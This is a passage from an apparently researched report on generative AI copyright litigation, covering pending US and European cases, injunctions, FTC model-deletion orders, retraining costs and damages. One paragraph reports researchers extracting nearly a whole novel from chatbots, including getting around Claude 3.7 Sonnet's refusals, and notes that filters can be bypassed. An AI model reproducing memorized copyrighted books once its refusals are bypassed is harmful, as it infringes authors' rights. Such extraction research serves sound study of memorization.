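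The judges also noted that Ross's software was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed two further differences between this case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly. The lack of creativity should have helped Ross, so plaintiffs with novels or journalism have a stronger argument on the second fair use factor than Thomson Reuters did. The other two differences favor frontier developers, because a chatbot that writes poems, software and legal advice is much harder to describe as a replacement for any one book or newspaper.

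Copyright owners and their critics both expect the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross to matter. The Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance, which favors wider access to knowledge, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had harmed fair use and misapplied merger. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The rule could have defeated the claim against Ross, because a headnote often stays close to the judge's words.

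The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The main suits against frontier developers are in California and New York, where judges may follow it but don't have to. But a plaintiff can sue a company where it is incorporated, and many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware. That gives new plaintiffs a reason to file there, although developers would ask to move the cases. Ross had until December 28 to ask the Supreme Court for review, or longer if it first sought a rehearing.

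### The New York Times case

In the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, one advantage the plaintiffs have over those in the California cases is that the Times has examples of copying. Its 2023 complaint included long passages that GPT-4 had reproduced nearly word for word. OpenAI answered that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get them, and that ordinary users do not read the newspaper this way. But Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for developers on the understanding that users received no substantial copies, and a judge in New York could not simply assume that.

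Second, developers do buy news. OpenAI has paid the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others, and the Times itself licenses articles to Amazon. The trial judge must follow a 1994 Second Circuit ruling about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles. The court held that lost license fees count as harm when the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That limit answers Chhabria's circularity objection, because owners cannot claim just any fee they can imagine. Developers can reply that the deals also pay for other things, such as access to archives and the right to display current articles, or that they signed them mainly to avoid being sued. If a court accepts the deals as proof of a market, each new license will weaken the fair use defense of developers sued later.

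The news plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). In September 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment. Microsoft argued that training the model behind its Copilot assistant was fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers replied that the companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The judge had not ruled when Rijo described the case on November 2.

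The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI carries the most political weight of the outside briefs, but the government's position has already failed to help one defendant. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to that position, and Thomson Reuters replied that the position did not support Ross (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). The court ruled against Ross a few weeks later. The ruling is weak evidence of how courts will decide generative AI cases, but it shows that judges will not automatically defer to the government.

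The government is also divided. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office took market dilution seriously in a pre-publication report on AI training. It concluded that a developer goes beyond fair use when it commercially uses vast numbers of works to produce competing ones, especially if it obtained the originals illegally. That same month, President Trump tried to dismiss the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court let her stay in the post while that dispute continues. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*, the office could now publish the report formally, which would help plaintiffs.

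Several briefs that OpenAI has publicized dispute the market dilution theory. Others defend training as a form of analysis. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the judge that developers do not copy works to read or distribute them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair, but that ChatGPT probably infringes when it fetches a web page and reproduces it in an answer. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would have to change its search features or license the content they reproduce, but it could keep training as before.

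The judge might also decline to rule and leave the case to a jury if the parties dispute an important fact, such as how many readers ChatGPT has taken from the Times. Bibas did this in the Ross case in 2023. That would leave the law unchanged for another year or more.

### Song lyrics and the next ruling

A decision about Claude may come first. In March 2026, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April. It says it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that when Claude produces lyrics, the user who asked for them is responsible (summarized in PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment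 against the music publishers*, 2026).

Copying lyrics is hard for a developer to defend because lyrics are short and creative, models tend to memorize them from the many websites where fans post them, and businesses that display them already pay for licenses. Lee nevertheless seemed open to Anthropic's defense at a hearing on October 21, and suggested that new "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, Lee called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answer about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Both remarks concern what Claude writes as much as how Anthropic trained it, so Lee may well rule differently on output and training.

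The publishers have a second, larger suit over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed its claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

The schedule has slipped repeatedly. In February 2026, *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic*, from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reported that the hearing had moved to July 15. It took place three months after that. Lee is also hearing a class action against Google over its generative models, in which the plaintiffs were already asking for more time. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, lawyers expected cases involving the image generator Stable Diffusion and the chipmaker Nvidia to reach this stage in 2026.

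On this record, a ruling that all training on protected work is unlawful looks unlikely. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes judges as moving toward agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The Ross opinion doesn't contradict this, because Ross's product had only one purpose. Developers are much more likely to suffer narrower defeats over pirated copies, memorized text that reaches users, or works such as news and lyrics that already have buyers. They can respond to these by buying copies, filtering outputs and licensing works, respectively. Market dilution is the theory that could turn a narrow defeat into a broad one, but no plaintiff has proved it yet.

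Plaintiffs are also looking for claims that do not depend on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on October 19, 2026, alleging that the company broke their websites' terms of service and bypassed technical barriers against scraping. If such claims succeed, a developer could lose access to web pages even in a country where training on them is lawful.

### Whether a model contains copies

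European law has no general fair use defense, but a 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analyzing them by computer), unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. A developer may therefore collect a lot of material for training in the European Union. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg confirmed that LAION, a nonprofit that builds image data sets, could rely on such exceptions when it downloaded a photographer's picture.

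The Munich Regional Court had found a limit a month earlier. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs. Anyone could ask ChatGPT for the words to one of them and get back most of the text. On November 11, 2025, the court reasoned as follows:

1. The lyrics were too long and too distinctive for the model to have produced them by chance, so it must have memorized them.
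2. A work that someone can retrieve from a model by a simple request is fixed in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It does not matter that those numbers only represent probabilities.
3. Fixing a work in a form from which it can be retrieved is copying, which needs the owner's permission.
4. The exception for data mining covers copies that a developer makes in order to analyze works. It does not cover copies that remain in the finished model.

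The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was not final when issued. GEMA does not want OpenAI to stop. It offers AI companies a license, for which it has asked 30% of their net revenue from generative AI.

On November 4, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected a similar theory. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of them. Getty dropped its claim over the training itself during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had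 contained a copy at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's parameters had never stored any photograph. Getty won only a small trademark claim, over early versions that had reproduced its watermark. In December 2025 it got permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

Part of the difference between the two courts comes from the evidence. The Munich judges had nine texts that the model had produced on request, while Getty did not rely on any photograph produced by Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion stores what it learned from billions of pictures in a few gigabytes, so it cannot hold copies of most of them, but it can hold a few. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from it. Under the Munich reasoning, the model would probably contain infringing copies of those hundred images but not of the rest. The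 London reasoning is harder to apply to the recovered images, because the judge considered how the model works in general and not what it had kept of any one picture.

The EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for all 27 member states. A Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google* to it in April 2025. Google's chatbot had summarized an article by Like Company, a publisher of news websites. The Hungarian court asked whether such a summary communicates the publisher's text to the public, whether training a chatbot counts as copying, whether the data mining exception covers it if so, and whether Google is responsible for what the chatbot writes when a user asks about the article. National courts must follow the answers, including the German courts handling GEMA's case. A broad answer against Google would reach further than any single American ruling, but the likely result would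 still be licensing, because EU law lets owners reserve their rights.

### Training in another country

Copyright is territorial, so American law governs copying in the United States, and a developer that makes all its copies in Japan is subject to Japanese law. This can help a developer a great deal. Getty dropped its most dangerous claim against Stability AI because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

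Several countries would be attractive places to train models. Since 2019, Japan has allowed people to copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner. Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021, and contracts cannot override it. Israel's Justice Ministry published an opinion in 2022 that most training is lawful. These rules do not make piracy safe. Singapore, for instance, requires lawful access to the works, so a developer that downloaded a pirated library like Anthropic's there might still be liable.

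A developer would have to collect the data abroad, train there, and send back the finished model, which is small enough to transmit over the internet. Its staff and customers could stay where they are. Computing power is the expensive part, and in many countries the developer would need American permission to import the chips. Developers already rent and build computing capacity abroad for other reasons. They would also have plenty of warning, since more than nineteen months passed between Bibas's final ruling against Ross and the appeals court's decision.

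Moving training abroad would not protect a developer from claims over models it has already trained. The copies it made in the United States remain there as evidence, and if that copying enabled later use abroad, some courts let the copyright owner claim a share of the foreign profits. For new models, the developer would need to rebuild its data set from sources outside the country and ensure that no engineer in the United States downloaded a working copy.

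A developer that trained a model abroad would also have to bring it back to the United States to run it there. If a model contains no copies of the works it was trained on, as the London judge held, running it in the United States copies nothing, and an American ruling against training would mean expense and delay for the developer. If the Munich judges are right, the developer makes a new copy of every memorized song or article each time it loads the model onto an American or German server, wherever the training took place. American courts have not settled this question. In 2024 Judge William Orrick let a group of artists pursue the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their pictures, and Getty is now suing Stability AI in California, where it does not face the same difficulty as in London.

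Even then, the developer's legal exposure would be limited to what the model had memorized. The developer could reduce memorization by removing duplicates from its data, or train the model not to recite. If a model were trained in Osaka on millions of books and could repeat none of them, it would be hard to challenge under either view, except perhaps through dilution. A dilution argument is doubtful too, because dilution is part of the fair use analysis. Fair use is a defense to copying, so the owner would first have to show some copying that American law covers.

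The European Union has tried to close this gap. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' reservations of rights. The act's preamble adds that this applies wherever the company trained the model. Judges can use the preamble to interpret the act, but it creates no duty by itself, and whether the EU can apply its copyright rules to copying in Japan or Texas is open to dispute. Still, a developer that wants European customers cannot assume that training elsewhere frees it from European copyright rules.

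A ruling that outlawed training on copyrighted work would delay a large developer only until it reorganized its data and found computing power abroad, but a small developer might be unable to move. The threat to leave may matter more than the move, because a judge who knows that developers can train in Japan has less reason to expect a ban to protect American authors, and Congress would have more reason to intervene.

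### When a ruling could bind a frontier developer

A trial judge's order binds the parties immediately unless a higher court stays it. Other developers have to worry only once an appeals court rules. A decision on fair use alone often cannot be appealed until the rest of the case ends, though a trial judge can ask the appeals court to take it early, as Bibas did. The dates below for New York and California assume a ruling in December 2026, an immediate appeal and the median times given earlier, 15.9 months in the Second Circuit and 11.5 in the Ninth. Any delay in the trial court would push these dates back.

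| Case | Stage | Earliest date it could bind a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Music publishers v. Anthropic (California) | Judge Lee heard summary judgment arguments in October 2026 | Anthropic: the day Lee rules. Others in the Ninth Circuit: about December 2027 |
| New York Times and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft (New York) | Summary judgment motions filed in September 2026; no ruling by November | OpenAI and Microsoft: the day the judge rules. Others in the Second Circuit: about April 2028 |
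| Google generative AI class action (California) | As of February 2026, motions due in July and plaintiffs seeking more time | Google: the day Lee rules |
| Kadrey v. Meta (California) | Meta won on fair use in June 2025; trial scheduled on other issues as of July 2026 | No date; an appeal on fair use must wait for the final judgment |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (Third Circuit) | Ruling against Ross upheld on September 29, 2026 | Already a precedent for suits in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not about generative AI |
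| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | OpenAI lost in November 2025; judgment not yet final then | OpenAI in Germany: when the judgment is final, or sooner if GEMA posts security to enforce it during an appeal |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | Permission to appeal granted in December 2025 | Developers that offer models in the UK: the day the Court of Appeal rules |
| Like Company v. Google (EU Court of Justice) | Referred by a Hungarian court in April 2025 | Developers across the EU: the day the court answers |

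## Whether courts would stop a model or order it destroyed

A plaintiff who defeats the fair use defense has proved infringement, but the judge still has to choose a remedy. If the judge only awards money, the developer can keep running its model. An order to stop using or destroy the model would take away something the developer may have spent months and hundreds of millions of dollars building.

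### The test for an injunction

Until 2006, American judges who found that a company had infringed a patent or copyright almost always ordered it to stop. Owners could use the threat of such an order to extract large settlements. The maker of the BlackBerry phone paid $612 million to settle one patent suit after the patent's owner had demanded $1 billion, as Sag and Samuelson recount in *Discovering eBay's Impact on Copyright Injunctions Through Empirical Evidence* (2023).

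The Supreme Court changed the rule that May, in *eBay v. MercExchange*. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on "buy it now" online sales, and an injunction would have shut down a popular service. The trial judge refused to issue one, reasoning that money was enough for MercExchange, which made its living by licensing patents. An appeals court reversed that decision because injunctions normally followed infringement. The Supreme Court held that they do not follow automatically, and that the owner must prove four things:

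1. Without an injunction, it will suffer irreparable harm.
2. Money would not adequately compensate it.
3. The hardship to each side, taken together, justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Judges took several years to apply the test consistently in copyright cases. Sag and Samuelson, law professors at Emory and Berkeley, counted how often federal trial judges granted the injunctions that copyright owners asked for:

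| Period | Permanent injunctions in contested cases | Preliminary injunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | 81% (26 of 32) | 63% (55 of 88) |
| 2007 to 2010 | 92% (24 of 26) | 50% (22 of 44) |
| 2011 to 2014 | 76% (19 of 25) | 41% (20 of 49) |
| 2015 to 2019 | 70% (16 of 23) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The evidence for the fall in permanent injunctions comes from a few dozen cases, and Sag and Samuelson caution that they can't prove *eBay* caused it. Even in the last period, an owner who won a contested case usually got an injunction, but few of those defendants resembled a frontier developer. Samuelson found in *Withholding Injunctions in Copyright Cases* that injunctions remain common against simple piracy. Judges have become more willing to refuse them when the owner can't show irreparable harm, when an injunction would hurt the defendant or the public too much, or when the owner is really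 trying to protect an interest other than copyright.

### Applying the test to a frontier model

No American judge has yet had to apply the test to a frontier model after finding that its training infringed copyright. A plaintiff would have trouble meeting each part of it.

Injunctions prevent future harm, and the developer has already made its training copies by the time a court rules. The plaintiff would therefore have to show that continued use of the model will do further damage, for example by reproducing the plaintiff's articles. Market dilution would suit this argument well, because the sales an author loses to a flood of competing books are hard to count. However, the plaintiff would first have to prove that the dilution is happening.

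The second step is difficult for publishers. To defeat fair use, they cite the licenses that developers have bought, but those deals also suggest that money is adequate compensation. The New York Times licenses articles to Amazon, so OpenAI can argue that the Times has already set a price for them. The Times could answer that a license fee doesn't cover the value of an owner's right to refuse a particular buyer.

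On hardship, the developer would point out that the plaintiff's works are a tiny part of what went into the model. Even before *eBay*, judges sometimes refused injunctions when a defendant had invested heavily in a large work and the infringing part was small. On the public interest, the court would consider the businesses and individuals who rely on the model. The Supreme Court suggested in 1994 that an injunction may not serve the public when the infringer had a plausible fair use defense. Two California judges have called training highly transformative, so a developer that lost elsewhere could still argue that its defense was plausible.

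Developers are most vulnerable to claims of piracy. A judge who would never shut down a chatbot might readily order its developer to stop using a library of pirated books. The developer would lose some training data, but it could keep the model and buy the books.

If a judge refuses to issue any injunction, the developer pays for its past infringement and probably a continuing royalty. In practice, it gets a compulsory license at a price the court sets.

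### Why Judge Lee refused an injunction against Anthropic

American courts have come closest to restricting a frontier developer's training data in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. The publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee for a preliminary injunction covering both the lyrics Claude produced and the lyrics Anthropic used in training.

The parties settled the first part in an agreement that the court approved at the start of January 2025. Anthropic kept its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and promised to apply similar ones to new models. Quinn Emanuel's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes the order as narrowing the dispute. Anthropic gave up very little, since it only had to continue and extend what it was already doing.

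The publishers' remaining request was that Lee forbid Anthropic to train future models on any lyrics they owned or controlled without a license. They did not ask for Anthropic to retrain its existing models or withdraw them from sale. Lee still refused, on March 25, 2025. Her first reason was that the order's scope was "elusive and poorly defined", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports. The eight publishers own or control rights in millions of songs, according to Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025), and the request extended to songs they might acquire later. They could not tell Lee how many songs it covered or give Anthropic a reliable way to check which ones.

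This matters because breaking an injunction is contempt of court. A developer that collects billions of web pages would risk contempt if one fan site in the collection quoted the chorus of a song whose rights a publisher had bought the week before.

Lee's second reason was that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement* sets out her analysis. The publishers said that Anthropic was damaging their reputation, but most of that damage would come from what Claude wrote, which the parties had already dealt with. They also said that training on lyrics reduced the fees they earned from lyric websites. Lee found no support for this, because those sites offer a different service and do not compete with Claude. Anthropic could also pay the publishers back for any lost fees. She did not decide whether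 the training was fair use.

The publishers have since dealt with part of the first problem by filing a motion in March 2026 that concerns a fixed list of 499 songs. If they win, they can ask for a permanent injunction that names each song, so Anthropic would know what it had to leave out. But a developer can find and remove 499 songs from its data without noticeably weakening the model. To slow a developer, an injunction would have to cover a large share of its data, and the larger that share, the harder it is to write an order that the developer can follow and a judge can enforce.

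### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

Model deletion came from a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and several privacy laws, and in 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy both the personal data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part". Wilf-Townsend, the Georgetown professor who doubts that courts will rein in AI, traced the orders that followed in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). The main ones are:

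| Company | Date of order | Data | What the company had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook data on tens of millions of people | Algorithms for targeting advertisements |
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | Users' photos | Face recognition models |
| WW (Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | 2022 | Children's data from a weight-loss app | Models and algorithms developed with it |
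| Ring, a maker of home cameras | 2023 | Customers' videos | Models developed with them, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, an education company | 2023 | Schoolchildren's data | Models and algorithms developed with it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2024 | Photos and videos of customers | Face recognition models |
| Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, data brokers | January 2025 | Location data | Models and other products developed with it |

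Nobody has published the size of these models. Wilf-Townsend found little about them or their training in the FTC's complaints, but he thinks the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum models were specialized tools that got most of their value from the unlawful data. Cambridge Analytica had gone out of business the year before the order against it. None of the companies in the table was a frontier developer, and losing a face recognition feature is very different from losing the product that brings in most of a company's revenue.

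The FTC was more lenient when the models mattered more. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data through YouTube but let the company keep the algorithm it had improved with that data. Rohit Chopra, one of the commissioners, objected that the fine did not take back this gain. In 2023 the FTC found that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant. It told Amazon not to use deleted recordings for new models but let it keep its existing models.

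These orders are also weak precedents. The FTC handles privacy cases almost entirely through settlements, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no company had challenged its power to order deletion. A frontier developer facing the loss of its main model would almost certainly challenge it.

The FTC's policy has since changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake product reviews. The order had not required the company to delete a model, but since the FTC withdrew this milder restriction on a small developer, it is unlikely to order the destruction of a leading American model.

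### Copyright law's power to destroy

A copyright owner can seek destruction without the FTC. In a final judgment, a court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. Local News Matters gives the example of a counterfeiter who presses pirated records. A judge can have both the records and the master disk destroyed, because the counterfeiter has no lawful use for either.

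The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI asks the court to order the destruction of every large language model and training set that contains the newspaper's work. That wording could cover models OpenAI has released since the Times sued in 2023. An order limited to the models that existed then would destroy products OpenAI has largely replaced. Four of the 16 generative AI copyright complaints filed by February 2024 asked courts to order models destroyed (Samuelson, 2024, *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*).

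Samuelson expects these requests to meet three obstacles. The training data and the model are separate, and are sometimes made by different organizations. Even if a developer infringed by copying articles into its training data, the model may contain no recognizable text from them. American courts have so far refused to hold that a product infringes just because its maker infringed at an earlier stage.

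Her second obstacle arises when a developer has released a model for anyone to download. Stability AI could delete its own copies of Stable Diffusion but could not find everyone else's. An order against Meta over its Llama models would face the same problem, and it would not bind the thousands of other developers who have built software on them, because they are not parties to the lawsuit. Deletion therefore works best against companies that keep their models on their own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic generally do with their best models.

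Copyright law allows judges to order a model destroyed but never requires it. They apply the same four-part test as for other permanent injunctions. Samuelson expects them to consider how much of the training data was lawful, how much the developer invested in the model, and how losing the model would affect the public.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered anyone to destroy a generative model. Thomson Reuters had asked for Ross's model to be destroyed, but Ross closed in 2021, and the Third Circuit's ruling in September 2026 addressed only whether Ross had infringed. Under its settlement with book authors, Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

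### The objection to "no bad bytes"

The FTC's usual wording covers any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful document is enough to have the entire model destroyed. He thinks the rule was reasonable for Everalbum but would be wildly disproportionate for a large language model.

He illustrates this with Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the data. If using those works had been unlawful, the rule would require destroying GPT-4, even though the model could write software and translate documents almost as well without them. One unlawfully copied 500-word blog post would have the same result.

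Deletion is also called algorithmic disgorgement, but that name is misleading here. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong, and deleting a whole model because of one blog post takes far more. Wilf-Townsend also worries that if any copyright owner could threaten a company's main product, each could demand a settlement payment unrelated to its own loss.

He would have judges begin by estimating roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, he would have them consider three more factors:

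- Culpability. A company that knowingly broke the law deserves a harsher remedy than one that relied on a supplier's false assurance.
- The balance of hardships, including the effect on outsiders. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbor's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and moving the wall would be ruinous, judges often let the wall stand and make the builder pay for the land.
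- Alternatives. A filter, further training or a fee for each infringing output might prevent the harm at much less cost.

A frontier model would probably survive the initial estimate even against a large group of plaintiffs. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement paid about $3,000 a book, which implies roughly 500,000 books. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 each. At that average, 500,000 books would contain 60 billion tokens, about 0.5% of a training set the size of GPT-4's. Well-edited books may be worth more to a model than the same amount of web text, but they would have to be worth about 200 times as much to account for half of the model's value. The plaintiffs would do better on culpability, because Anthropic knew the books came from pirate sites.

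Even a deletion order might not lead to deletion. Wilf-Townsend points out that a private plaintiff can agree not to enforce the order in return for payment. If a model earns billions of dollars a year and the authors who sued would rather have money, both sides gain from that deal. A regulator can't properly sell its orders this way, so an FTC order is more likely to end with the model's destruction. A campaigner who hopes to slow AI by paying for authors' lawsuits would need plaintiffs who refuse to settle, however much they are offered.

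### Deletion as a deterrent

Some supporters of deletion want it to be severe, because a company that has to delete only its data keeps the model and can even use it to help train the next one. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the remedy should show companies that collecting data illegally to train AI is "not worth it". If regulators order deletion, they also don't have to work out how large a fine would deter a company as rich as Google. Deletion also stops any continuing harm from the model, which a fine does not.

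This is a good argument for deletion when a company took data in secret and built its product almost entirely from it. It is weaker against frontier developers, who started training when nobody knew whether it was lawful. The threat of deletion can deter them only if they believe a judge might order it, and the record so far gives them little reason to believe that. Still, even a small chance of losing a main product could lead a developer to settle or buy licenses.

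In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the legal scholar Christina Lee separates deletion for harms done in creating a model, such as taking data unlawfully, from deletion for harms done in using it, a distinction that many supporters of deletion overlook. Everalbum's order is of the first type, while Rite Aid's is closer to the second because the main complaint was that its system had wrongly identified customers as criminals. Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall, and argues that both types are often unsuitable because many companies contribute to one AI system. Deleting a model may hurt customers who did nothing wrong while a supplier who caused the problem loses nothing.

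Her distinction also shows what a developer could do after losing. If the wrong was in the data, the developer can train an equally capable model on lawful data. A new model may be just as dangerous, whatever its data, if the wrong was in the use. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 object mainly to what the models do, so deleting one of those models for copyright infringement would give them a delay without addressing their complaint.

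### Whether the model is itself a copy

Samuelson's first obstacle depends on whether a model contains a copy of a book. If it does, the copyright owner can argue that the model is an infringing copy, like the pirated record. If users can extract the book, the model also resembles the master disk. Research on memorization has strengthened both arguments for some works.

Cooper and colleagues ran their 2025 memorization test on Llama models held on their own machines. It was less clear whether commercial chatbots, which have safeguards, would also reproduce whole books. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They gave each chatbot the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel, though the researchers made no attempt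 to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but it produced nearly the whole book once the researchers had got around its refusals. GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before it stopped.

These results undercut the claim that language models keep only general patterns. But they also show that memorization varies widely from book to book, which makes it harder to treat a model as a copy of everything it was trained on. J. K. Rowling could plausibly call Claude 3.7 Sonnet a copy of her novel. An author whose book no one can extract from a model can argue only that training on it was infringement, and American courts have so far been reluctant to extend that argument to the finished model.

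A judge who agreed with Rowling could order something short of destroying the model, even though one novel is harder to remove from a model's parameters than one record from a warehouse. The statute allows "other reasonable disposition," which could include an order to make the book unavailable.

### Filters and unlearning

The simplest such order would require an output filter, which checks each answer against a list of protected texts and blocks close matches. The developer can also train the model further to refuse requests for those texts. Neither method removes the copy from the model, and determined users can sometimes get around both, as the researchers did with Claude. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges may have to accept safeguards that work most of the time. Anthropic's agreement with the publishers over song lyrics relied on safeguards of this kind.

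Unlearning is meant to go further, by changing the model's parameters so that it no longer holds a particular text. Retraining from scratch without the text would do this reliably, but unlearning is meant to get the same result with a small fraction of the computation. One common method continues training the model, but makes it worse at predicting the text instead of better.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested eight methods for removing text from models trained on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most at least partly stopped the models from reciting the text. But all except one left strong traces that an outsider could use to tell what the developer had tried to remove, and many made the models worse at other tasks. The methods also worked poorly when there was a lot of text to remove or when requests came one after another, and a developer facing thousands of copyright owners would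 have to handle both.

Text that a model seems to have unlearned can come back. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues compressed models that had been through unlearning by storing each parameter less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The models that had also been trained to keep their general abilities retained, on average, 21% of the supposedly removed knowledge before compression and 83% after. A plaintiff could use such a result to argue that the model had contained the infringing copy all along.

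A filter may be enough for a judge who wants to prevent infringing answers, but not for one who thinks the copy inside the model is itself unlawful. In that case, the unreliability of unlearning makes retraining more likely. A German court has applied similar reasoning to Suno, an American company with an AI music generator. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court prohibited Suno from reproducing six compositions in Germany by keeping them memorized in its model, according to Conventus Law. The ruling also covered Suno's training in the United States and the music it produced. Suno could respond by licensing the six compositions, retraining without them, or keeping the model out of Germany.

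### How long retraining would take

As a hypothetical example, suppose a court ordered a frontier developer to destroy its best model, which took 90 days to train on every chip in its cluster. The cluster has since doubled in size. If twice as many chips do the work twice as fast, the developer can train a replacement in 45 days and, with 30 days of testing, have it ready in 75. If it can spare only half of the enlarged cluster, training takes 90 days again and the total rises to 120.

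Several things could make the delay longer. The developer would first have to remove the disputed works from its data and satisfy the court that they were gone, which might take longer than the training. It would also have to repeat the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Doubling the number of chips usually less than doubles the training speed. The replacement model might also be worse if the removed works were valuable.

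Other factors would shorten the delay from having to retrain a destroyed model. The developer would see the order coming and could begin retraining during the trial, or during an appeal if the court granted a stay. It could use better methods than it had the first time, and deleting the old model would free the chips that had been running it for customers. After years of litigation, the developer might already have a newer model trained on different data, in which case it might not bother to replace the old one.

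The example also omits other planned uses of the cluster. If the developer had planned to train a more capable model on it, that model would be up to 45 days late, even if customers never noticed the replacement. Rivals outside the lawsuit would keep training, so the frontier as a whole might not slow.

The wording of the order could matter more than any of these figures. Developers often use one model to write or grade training data for the next. If the order covered only the named model, the developer could keep the later ones. If it used the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" and a judge read that to include models trained on the named model's output, the developer might have to go back several generations and rebuild its training data as well as its models.

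## What damages, settlements and lost data cost a developer

A developer that loses an American copyright case should mostly expect to pay damages, and the amount depends heavily on how many of the copied works qualify for statutory damages.

### Statutory damages for millions of works

A copyright owner who wins can claim its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which Congress set at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, meaning the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. An infringer with good reason to think it was acting lawfully may owe as little as $200 per work.

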